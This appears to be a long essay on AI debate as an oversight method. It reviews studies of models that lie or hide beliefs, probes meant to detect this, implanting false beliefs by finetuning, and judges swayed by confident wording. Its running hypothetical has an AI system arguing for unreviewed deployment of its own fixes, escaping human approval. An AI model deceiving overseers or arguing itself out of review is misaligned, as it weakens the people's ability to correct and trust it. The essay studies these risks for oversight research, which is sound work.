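A company that can't tell from the debate whether a debater is sincere might test the debater's honesty separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy independently. It uses the traditional definition of lying, and counts a model as inaccurate if its belief is false.

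For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide. They then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the neutral answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief and didn't count its statement as a lie.

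Among the early-2025 models in the main results, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. To check their labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers matched the labels 84% of the time.

Their definitions give an odd set of results for the deployment debate:

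| Debater | Claims in the debate | Believes | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Unreviewed deployment is safe | It is unsafe | Lies | Accurate |
| Sincere debater | Unreviewed deployment is safe | It is safe | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Opponent that shares the error but must disagree | Unreviewed deployment is unsafe | It is safe | Lies | Inaccurate |

Of the three debaters, only the sincere one passes as honest. The opponent fails even though it is defending the correct answer, so a judge who used honesty scores to pick the winner would choose the wrong side.

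Ren and colleagues also left out opinions and widely disputed questions, because they wanted to study lies about facts that anyone can check. The safety of unreviewed deployment isn't that kind of fact. Their method also assumes that neutral questions give the model no reason to lie, which is doubtful if an honest answer could reduce the model's freedom.

### What lie detectors detect

Some researchers try to judge a model's honesty from its internal activations. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish the activations behind true or honest statements from those behind false or dishonest ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Even a perfect detector of these would not flag a falsehood that the model sincerely believes.

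Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) make the same distinction in *Did you lie?*: a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Some earlier tests of lie detectors may therefore have counted sincere or reflexive statements as lies.

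So they trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. One had learned that its user was female. It chose feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears, so that guessing scores 0.5:

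| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations behind the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The debater in the deployment case could therefore be lying even if a detector classifies it as honest.

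Lie detectors can also measure the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on questions where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. All but one of the probes usually rated the false answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect obedience. The exception gave inverted results on several other tests. A new probe, which the researchers trained on examples where obedience and truth conflict, made no mistakes on this test. Debate rules require each debater to defend its side, so a probe that detects obedience might rate a debater as truthful when it is lying to follow the rules.

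None of these experiments measures how detectors respond to sincere error. Von Klinski and colleagues excluded questions the model got wrong, and Cooney and colleagues, in their tests of prompted lying, kept only questions the model could answer correctly. Both groups wanted to find cases where a model contradicts what it knows.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss false arguments that the debater sincerely believes. Suppose a company hears 200 arguments for giving AI systems more freedom. One hundred are sound and sincere, 40 are lies, and 60 are false but sincerely believed. The detector removes the 40 lies, but 60 of the remaining 160 arguments are still false, so the share of false arguments falls only from 50% to 37.5%.

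A reliable pass would still help the company decide what to do next. Pressing the system about what it is hiding would be pointless, and a second copy of it would be a poor opponent because it probably holds the same belief. The company would do better to bring in a different model or have someone study the backup routine.

### Models trained to believe something false

Researchers can now deliberately produce something close to a sincere debater. In synthetic document finetuning, they generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if a false claim were true, and train a model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with 24 claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One version learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

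The trained models used the false claims in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven. When Slocum and colleagues warned a model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, its belief weakened only slightly. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the false claim over four turns. Most of the trained models kept believing it, and some tried to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet by citing details from the invented documents. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up.

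That exchange was much like a debate with a sincere debater. The debater usually didn't change its mind, which shows that opposition often fails to correct a sincere debater. But the experiment had no judge, so it doesn't show whether opposition would expose such a debater to others. An outsider reading the transcript might have sided with the critic, who knew the correct answer and was pointing out contradictions.

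Slocum and colleagues also used probes to compare the implanted claims with the model's genuine knowledge. Plausible false claims looked much like genuine knowledge, so a probe that reads truth from activations would tend to mark them as true. It would correctly detect what the model believes, even though the belief is false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were easier to distinguish and held up less well under questioning. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Cross-examination could expose a belief like that, but would be much less useful against the claim that backups are safe, because that claim doesn't contradict anything the model knows.

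The trained models may not believe the claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief with the same imperfect methods as any other, and that the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Researchers can still compare training methods by how well the resulting beliefs resist argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. Its beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but gave way to repeated challenge more than beliefs that researchers had trained in one at a time.

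These methods make the missing control feasible. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that lead it to believe a plausible false claim, and put the same documents in a second copy's prompt. Both copies would have the same material to argue from, but probably only the first would believe the claim. Each would defend it against the same opponent, before judges who had already given their own view. If the trained copy won more often, belief would be the likely reason. The claim could be a self-serving one, such as that AI systems can safely deploy their own fixes, but the model would have learned it from documents, and such a belief may not arise that way in practice.

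## Whether judges are swayed by confidence and signs of sincerity

A judge who can't settle a dispute on its substance may side with the debater who sounds surer or more sincere. Whether that helps depends on what the judge is responding to, which could be signs that a claim is true, signs that the speaker believes it, or features of speech that indicate neither. Signs of belief help a judge catch a liar, but they count in favour of a debater who sincerely believes something false.

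### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 reports and 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, people watched strangers make statements about a minute long, usually half of them lies, and judged which were lies without a polygraph or any other aid. The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

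A judge's belief is therefore weak evidence that a speaker is truthful. If half of all statements are lies, a statement that a judge believes has about a 54% chance of being truthful. Judges who had already seen the speaker were slightly more accurate than those who hadn't (56% against 52%). *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

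These experiments compare lies with truths and leave out sincere mistakes. Someone who is sincerely wrong has nothing to conceal, so judges should believe them about as often as someone telling the truth. Suppose judges hear 100 true claims, 100 lies and 100 sincere falsehoods, and believe 61, 53 and 61 of them respectively. Of the 175 claims they believe, 61 would be true. That is 35%, barely above the 33% that would be true if they believed every claim.

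### Confidence as a cue

Researchers had two explanations for this poor performance. Judges might look for the wrong signs, or liars might give off too few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond tested both by comparing the behaviour that makes judges suspect a lie with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying.

Judges tended to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1) or ambivalent (0.49). A correlation of 0.59 is roughly what would appear if judges suspected 80% of the speakers in the less competent-seeming half and 20% of the rest. Eye contact was only weakly correlated with suspicion (−0.15), although people in 51 of 58 countries mentioned gaze more often than any other sign of lying.

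The differences between liars and truth-tellers are small. Liars give fewer details, for example, but the correlation between lying and detail is only −0.20. On the same rough conversion, 60% of liars would fall in the less detailed half of speakers, compared with 40% of truth-tellers. Judges rely on this cue more than is warranted, since the correlation between detail and being judged deceptive is −0.37. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the cues are weak. These estimates may be too high, because small studies with striking results are easier to publish.

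They therefore expect more from methods that make liars behave differently than from teaching judges what to look for. Cross-examination is one such method, but a debater who sincerely believes the argument responds to it as a truth-teller would.

A confident speaker avoids seeming incompetent or ambivalent, which could put a sincere debater's opponent at a disadvantage in the deployment case. The sincere debater can say flatly that 3,000 fixes have caused no catastrophe and that none is coming. If the opponent doesn't know about the dangerous backup routine, its best reply is that nobody knows enough to be sure, which may sound ambivalent. The opponent can partly avoid this by saying it is certain that 3,000 fixes are too few to be sure, and uncertain only about what the next one will do.

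Confidence might also backfire when someone exposes an error. The lie-detection experiments can't measure this, because the judge usually hears a single statement and no reply. Invented numbers show what the answer would depend on:

| How the debater words a false claim | Judge accepts it if nobody exposes the error | Judge accepts it if the opponent exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently | 60% | 20% |
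| With hedges | 50% | 35% |

Here a debater gains 10 points from confident wording when the error stays hidden and loses 15 when the opponent exposes it, so confidence helps on average if exposure happens in fewer than 40% of debates. Even a harsh penalty for exposed overconfidence does little when exposure is rare. An opponent who shares the sincere debater's belief might expose the error in only 10% of debates, and confident wording would then gain 7.5 points on average.

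### What survives in a transcript

AI debates usually reach the judge as text, which removes gaze, fidgeting and tone of voice, but the loss is small. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who read transcripts told lies from truths about as well as those who heard the speaker, with or without video. Judges who saw only silent video did worst, at about chance (50.5%).

In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 participants each judge eight accounts of unpleasant personal experiences, half of them invented, as video, audio or text. The format made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected video to make judgements worse.

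Text also hides some signs of having a stake in the outcome, possibly including an uneasy look. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, judges watching silent video believed 47% of speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed, compared with 54% of other speakers. This motive made no difference to how truthful speakers sounded.

What remains is the content and the wording. Bogaard and colleagues also asked participants how 17 verbal cues relate to lying. Four of them matter for debate:

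| Cue | What earlier research found in liars | Participants who expected more of it in liars | Participants who expected less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistencies | More | 76% | 6% |
| Coherence | Less | 25% | 51% |
| Detail | Less | 37% | 35% |
| Correcting oneself | Less | 60% | 15% |

Most people interpret inconsistency correctly but misread self-correction, which is more common in truthful accounts. They split evenly when asked what detail indicates, although in practice judges tend to suspect people who give little of it. Participants with more accurate beliefs about these cues rated truthful accounts somewhat more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at spotting invented ones.

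Under the original rules of debate, a debater that changes its answer partway through loses. Training would therefore discourage self-correction, a habit that goes with honesty in people. Even without that rule, human judges would probably have held the change against the debater.

The other cues apply to AI debaters only if models resemble people in the relevant way. A person who invents a story has to think up each detail, while a language model can produce a page of them with almost no extra computation. Consistency is more promising because an opponent can test it. A sincere debater would still do well on every cue that readers trust. In the deployment case, it can describe the 3,000 fixes in any amount of detail and tell one coherent story, and it sees nothing to correct.

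### Rhetorical style in AI debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, tested how much presentation sways people who judge AI debates. It used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had suspected that character most. Both debaters could use only facts from the story.

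Each debate had six turns. The debaters first described the case, then made their arguments, then replied to each other. The researchers wrote one plain version per story and then rewrote one side's arguments and replies in four ways:

- Anchoring changed where the debater brought in earlier information, to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they hear first.
- Verbosity made the case longer and added a supporting reason.
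- Jargon added technical or legal-sounding language.
- Fallacy added faulty reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation or a false choice between two options.

They applied each change to the correct side and to the wrong side, in two variants. With the four plain versions, that made 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

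The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a plain debate would have split judges evenly, about 59% would choose the rewritten side. The estimates for each change ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the four effects differed.

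The 8.6-point effect is probably larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because of how the researchers selected the debates. Six AI models judged every rewritten debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. They didn't use human verdicts to select debates, so the result isn't circular.

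At least one of the four changes also altered the substance. The verbose side had an extra reason as well as more words, and a judge could sensibly give that reason some weight.

The study tested debaters' style rather than their sincerity. The researchers assigned every side without regard to what the debaters believed, and none of the rewrites made a debater sound more or less certain. The fallacy condition comes closest to sincere error, because people make hasty generalisations, such as "No catastrophe in 3,000 fixes, so none is coming", without meaning to deceive anyone. But the estimated effect of that condition could easily be zero (the interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0 points).

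Judges seem to have had trouble telling which debater was right, which may have made them easier to sway with style. They were right about half the time overall, 63% when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But the order was fixed for each story, with the correct side going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it went second may simply have been harder.

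Two further findings suggest defences, though neither shows cause and effect. Participants who identified the side with the altered rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. However, only 30% identified it, and they were asked after giving their verdict, when those who had rejected a side had more reason to call it biased. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on factors such as motive or opportunity. Attention to evidence would also help against a sincere debater, as long as the debate contains the evidence that matters.

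### Debaters who both expect to win

A judge could ask each debater how sure it is. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an experiment in which models did this throughout a debate, betting on their own chance of winning after the opening, the rebuttal and the closing speech. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups:

| Set-up | Average bet at the opening | Average bet at the close | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
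|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, reminded that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%. When different models debated each other, their estimates added up to about 167% by the end. Debaters became more confident as they heard more from the other side, even when they started at exactly 50% after a reminder. College debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study that the paper cites, they put their chances at about 65% on average, but their individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

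A judge learns almost nothing from a bet of 83% if the opponent is likely to bet the same. The difference between two bets might still be informative, since the more confident debater could be right more often. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no reliable record of who won. The jurors were AI models, which disagreed with each other, and the same model sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

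The models estimated their chance of winning, so even a well-calibrated bet would not show whether their arguments were correct. A debater can be sure of winning because the judge is easy to persuade.

The models' public bets also differed from their private reasoning in 20.4% of the cases where that reasoning contained a number, and the public bet was usually higher. But making bets public didn't raise the average, so most of the overconfidence can't be an attempt to bluff the opponent. It looks more like real miscalibration, which a sincere debater would share.

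Telling models to consider why the opponent might win mostly stopped their average confidence from rising during the debate (it went from 67% to 70%), but left their starting overconfidence in place. A judge who wants to use stated confidence would do better to penalize debaters for errors with a proper scoring rule, where the true answer eventually becomes known, or to follow prover-estimator debate, which never asks the prover for its own probability.

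### AI judges and confident wording

Most training would use AI judges, and there is less evidence about how wording affects them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* cites Agarwal and Khanna's *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), which found that confident, wordy reasoning can persuade language models to accept falsehoods. Because language models tend to favour longer answers even when the extra text doesn't improve them, this result doesn't show what effect confidence has on its own, or whether an AI judge marks a debater down for saying "probably".

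The screening in the Brown experiment has the same limitation. It shows that AI judges can be sensitive to style, since every rewritten debate that people read had moved at least one of six AI judges. But the researchers regenerated any rewrite that moved none of the judges until a version moved at least one, so we can't tell how sensitive the judges were without knowing how many attempts that took.

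Training could make the problem worse. According to the same 2025 paper, earlier research found that training on human preferences leads models to express high certainty even when they are wrong. If AI judges also reward certainty, self-play would push debaters to express even more of it. A debater whose tone comes from its reward rather than its evidence would sound equally sure of everything, so judges could not use its confidence to tell whether a claim is true or whether the debater believes it.

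Researchers could test whether confident wording sways a judge by taking finished debates with known answers and changing only the markers of certainty. For example, "this will not happen" would become "this probably won't happen", while the length and evidence stayed the same. Making such changes to both correct and incorrect sides could also show whether the wording makes the judge less accurate.

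### What the judge already believes

A judge's starting view can matter more than the debaters' manner, but people can overcome a false one. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate moved human judges from a false belief to a true one far more often than the reverse.

The judges' own confidence was more informative than the debaters' in the betting experiment. After reading a debate, human judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those with confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. A company could act on those and review the rest.

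However, a judge's confidence is informative only if the judge has heard both sides. Consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one side, made human judges more confident but no more accurate. An engineer who hears only the system's case for unreviewed deployment could likewise become more confident without being more likely to make the right decision.

AI judges had more trouble with false starting beliefs. To create them, Carro and colleagues put a true or false general view into the judge's instructions. The share of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4 then changed as follows:

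| Format | Judges given a true view | Judges given a false view |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% before, 93.4% after | 13.1% before, 8.1% after |
| Consultancy | 92% before, 75% after | 11% before, 21% after |

Debate moved both groups of judges further towards what they already believed. In consultancy, where the consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, both groups moved towards the middle. A plausible explanation is that judges in a debate can always find an argument for their own view, whereas in consultancy they have only the consultant's case to go on.

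Other models behaved differently. Among judges with a false view, accuracy after a debate fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still left about four in five Gemini judges wrong.

These judges may not have believed anything false. Their instructions asked them to answer from an assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction. This possibility, which Carro and colleagues acknowledge, makes the experiment weaker evidence about judges whose training has given them a false belief.

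In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had previously tested judges with mainstream beliefs and judges with sceptical ones. As Carro and colleagues describe the results, debate helped more than consultancy, although human judges improved less than in the 2026 experiment, having started out more accurate. AI judges with human-like personas did better than both people and AI judges without personas, whereas in the 2026 experiment, AI judges instructed to hold particular beliefs ended up only about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two sets of instructions may have differed in how far they overrode what the models already knew.

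Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of AI judges gained little from voting, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

Discussion among identical AI judges could favour the wrong side. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. If every judge of the deployment debate is a copy of one model that already favours giving AI systems more freedom, any judges added to the panel will mostly share that view. A mixed panel is more likely to include a judge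 who doesn't.

### Signs of sincerity that remain untested

The experiments on AI debate cover length, jargon, framing, fallacies and the debaters' own bets, and they compare debaters arguing for and against their measured beliefs. The lie-detection research suggests other cues that could matter more, such as hedging, admitting a weak point, correcting an earlier statement and openly professing sincerity. None of these debate experiments varied those cues separately.

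Admitting a weak point could make judges trust a debater either less or more. In the deployment case, a debater might volunteer that it has tested backups least. If judges read this as ambivalence, they will mark the debater down for giving them the fact they most need. If they read it as candour, they may trust its conclusion more than they should, and training could teach debaters to admit harmless weaknesses to win trust.

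Judges can also consider whether the debater stands to gain, which is a different kind of cue from confidence or apparent sincerity. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people see truthfulness as most virtuous when it goes against the speaker's own interest. A self-serving argument is the reverse case, and a judge can demand stronger evidence for it without deciding whether the speaker is lying. This caution applies to both liars and sincere debaters, but it would also make it harder for an AI to win with a sound argument for giving it more freedom. Researchers could test the effect of this cue by giving all the judges the same transcript and telling half of them that the debater would gain from the verdict.

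## Human advocates who persuade themselves and witnesses who are sincerely wrong

Lawyers, competitive debaters and witnesses, often with something to gain, have long tried to persuade judges who know less than they do. Many believed what they said and were wrong. Irving and colleagues point to this record in their 2018 proposal for AI debate, noting that experts in court explain details to judges and juries with no knowledge of the field. They suggest that understanding when legal argument reaches the truth, and when it fails to, would help in designing AI debates.

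Competitive debate is an imperfect comparison here because its debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. In AI debate, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in a single argument, which lets the dispute narrow to one contested point. Irving and his co-authors worry that human judges may find this narrower rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

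### Whether self-deception makes people more convincing

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false story shows no signs of conscious deceit and avoids the mental effort of lying. Others may also punish them less if they discover the deception. If the theory is right, self-deception protects people against several methods that might expose a liar in a debate, including a judge's search for signs of lying and a rule that punishes deliberate lies.

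Other researchers objected in commentaries published alongside the article. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, points out that people who believe their own stories aren't lying, and that the evidence contradicts the theory's claim that people detect lies well. If people detect lies poorly, deceiving himself helps a liar little. Judges in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined believed truths only about 8 percentage points more often than lies, so a liar who came to look exactly like a truth-teller would gain no more than that. Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, suggests that people may deceive better by not caring about the truth than by deceiving themselves.

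In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) accepts the theory where there is an audience to fool, but distinguishes self-deception from ordinary bias. A self-deceiver has both an accurate and a distorted picture of the same fact, and the part of the mind with the accurate picture controls what information reaches the other part. A badly calibrated thermostat has only one picture, so it can't be self-deceived. Questioning might therefore bring out a self-deceiver's accurate picture, if it survives somewhere, but a person or machine with a single biased estimate has no more accurate one to reveal.

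Pinker also explains why false beliefs are harmful. Suppose someone who tends to overdress resets their thermometer to read 5 degrees too high. They will dress better, but they will also leave their plants outside on a freezing night, because more than one decision depends on the reading. An opponent can therefore look for errors in other decisions that depend on the same belief. If the system that maintains the payments company's software sincerely overrates its own reliability, it will probably also test its fixes too little, and the company can check that in its records.

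Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the theory that people become overconfident in order to persuade others. In their experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a reward for accuracy. Accurate estimates would have averaged 50%, because half of each group is in the top two. People who didn't know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who knew they would try to persuade interviewers averaged 62.0%.

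That difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), and excluding one unusually modest participant makes it nonsignificant. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 54.4% versus 60.8%.

To test whether confidence helps, the researchers gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so some people became more confident by luck. Each contestant then told four interviewers, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. The interviewers' estimate rose by about 0.32 points for each extra point of private confidence (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Most of the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number the contestant said aloud, so how contestants spoke seems to have mattered too.

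On these figures, the 4 to 6 points of extra confidence from expecting to persuade someone would have raised an interviewer's estimate by only 1 or 2 points. Each interviewer heard from four competing contestants but couldn't question them, and the contestants couldn't challenge each other's claims. The experiment is therefore closer to a very short consultancy than to a debate, and it doesn't show what happens to self-deceived confidence when someone challenges it.

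Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern when people persuaded others in writing, which is closer to how AI systems debate. Participants who expected to have to persuade someone overestimated their performance more than other participants did, and they looked for feedback in ways that made good news more likely. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

### Debaters who come to believe the side they drew

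*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where debaters face an opponent and a random draw decides which side of a motion they argue. They have 15 minutes to prepare and may not do research. Because the draw doesn't depend on what debaters already think, any later difference in belief between the two sides must come from having to argue.

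The researchers measured belief in three ways. First, they asked debaters how likely certain claims were to be true, choosing claims that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for instance, they asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Second, they asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Third, they had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Accurate answers to the first two types of question improved a debater's chance of a cash prize.

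| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps from −4 to 4) | 0.1, not significant | 0.2 |

The later confidence figure comes only from the two online competitions, where the gap beforehand was 6.9. None of the three gaps changed significantly during the debate. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could have missed a smaller correction.

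The debaters did listen to their opponents. At the online competitions, the average number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. An hour of opposing argument also seems to have moved them on matters they weren't defending, as their political disagreements shrank. Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion gave facts supporting it 4.6 points more credence than the others did, and afterwards only 1.4 points more. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that politics mattered less because many people were arguing against their own leanings, while the debate kept reinforcing the side each person had been assigned.

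Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference to the bias. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the rest, but they were no less biased about the strength of their side's case. Debaters showed the bias even though adjudicators at the online competitions predicted it quite well.

It also made them less accurate. The adjudicators, who answered the same questions without a side to argue, had a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for debaters. Anyone who answered "50%" every time would have had a 75% chance, so the adjudicators were overconfident too.

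These shifts are small. A 7-point gap means each side moved about 3.5 points from a neutral person's position, which is far from conviction. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. Effects in those studies ranged from 0.11, in the written task of Soldà and colleagues, to about 1.5. Their average may be inflated because striking results are easier to publish.

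It is less clear whether believing one's side helps a debater win. Debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs favoured the side they had drawn, including beliefs measured before they knew the motion. However, each of the three estimates reached only p < 0.10, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. The random draw makes this a better test than Carro and colleagues' comparison of AI debaters arguing for and against their beliefs. But it shares one of that study's problems, because the analysis adjusts for the motion and the debater's general skill but not for which side the adjudicators already preferred.

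Competition motions have no correct answer, so this evidence doesn't measure whether debate exposed a false claim. It does suggest that a judge shouldn't expect the debater to concede.

### Lawsuits, fees and expert opinions

Lawsuits give both sides a financial stake. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues had 160 people negotiate over a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same documents. Those on the motorcyclist's side named a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than their opponents did and expected the judge to award about $14,500 more.

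In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues then had some pairs learn their roles before reading the documents and others afterwards. Only 6% of the pairs who learned their roles afterwards failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who knew them from the start. Knowing the roles first also widened the disagreement about a fair settlement by about 1.09 standard deviations, according to the comparison by Schwardmann and colleagues. A 2019 replication by Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner found a smaller but still substantial effect of 0.65.

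The result suggests that much of the bias enters while people read the evidence. When developers assign roles, they could therefore have a model assess the evidence before they tell it which side to defend. But a self-serving argument doesn't depend on an assigned role. The payments system has information about whose freedom is at stake before it opens the log of 3,000 fixes, so developers can't withhold that information until it has read the log.

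*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with a remedy that doesn't depend on timing. The researchers told negotiators about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The payments company could likewise require the system to write the best case for keeping human approval before arguing against it. However, the negotiators had a reason to use the weaknesses they found, because both sides lost money if they failed to settle, whereas a debater in a zero-sum game gains nothing by moving towards its opponent.

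Professional training doesn't reliably prevent the bias either. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of defence experts would.

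The experts used standard scoring instruments, and the differences were larger on the one that left more to their judgement. The experiment didn't measure what the experts believed, so some may have knowingly skewed their scores to please a client. A court faces the same uncertainty but doesn't have to resolve it. If two experts score the same file differently, the court can ask which items they disagree about and look at the evidence for each.

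Opposing human advocates can expose each other's self-serving arguments because their biases point in opposite directions. When both AI debaters are copies of a model that would gain from the same verdict, their disagreement may not reveal the bias they share.

### Eyewitnesses under cross-examination

A mistaken eyewitness is the closest human counterpart to a sincere debater, at least in certainty. Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification*, staged a theft in front of unsuspecting students and asked them to identify the thief from photographs. Some picked the thief and others picked an innocent person. The researchers then cross-examined these witnesses and showed recordings of the questioning to mock jurors.

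The jurors couldn't tell the accurate witnesses from the mistaken ones. They believed about 80% of the witnesses who had picked the wrong person. A witness's confidence strongly influenced whether jurors believed them, although it was a poor guide to whether they were right. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor repeated the test in 1989 in a more realistic courtroom setting, where lawyers examined and cross-examined the witnesses. Jurors again failed to tell the two groups apart.

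Cross-examiners had little to uncover in these experiments. Questioning can reveal that a witness stood too far away or has changed their account, but a mistaken witness who had a decent view and tells a consistent story passes both checks, and has no hidden knowledge of the right answer to expose. The jurors also had no other evidence about who committed the theft, so the experiments show how little questioning achieves alone, not how often whole trials go wrong.

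Wixted and Wells (2017) later reviewed studies of line-ups in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* and concluded that witnesses who are highly confident at their first line-up are usually right, if the line-up is run properly. A proper line-up contains one suspect among people who also fit the description of the culprit. The officer running it doesn't know which person is the suspect, tells the witness that the culprit may not be there, and writes down the witness's confidence at once.

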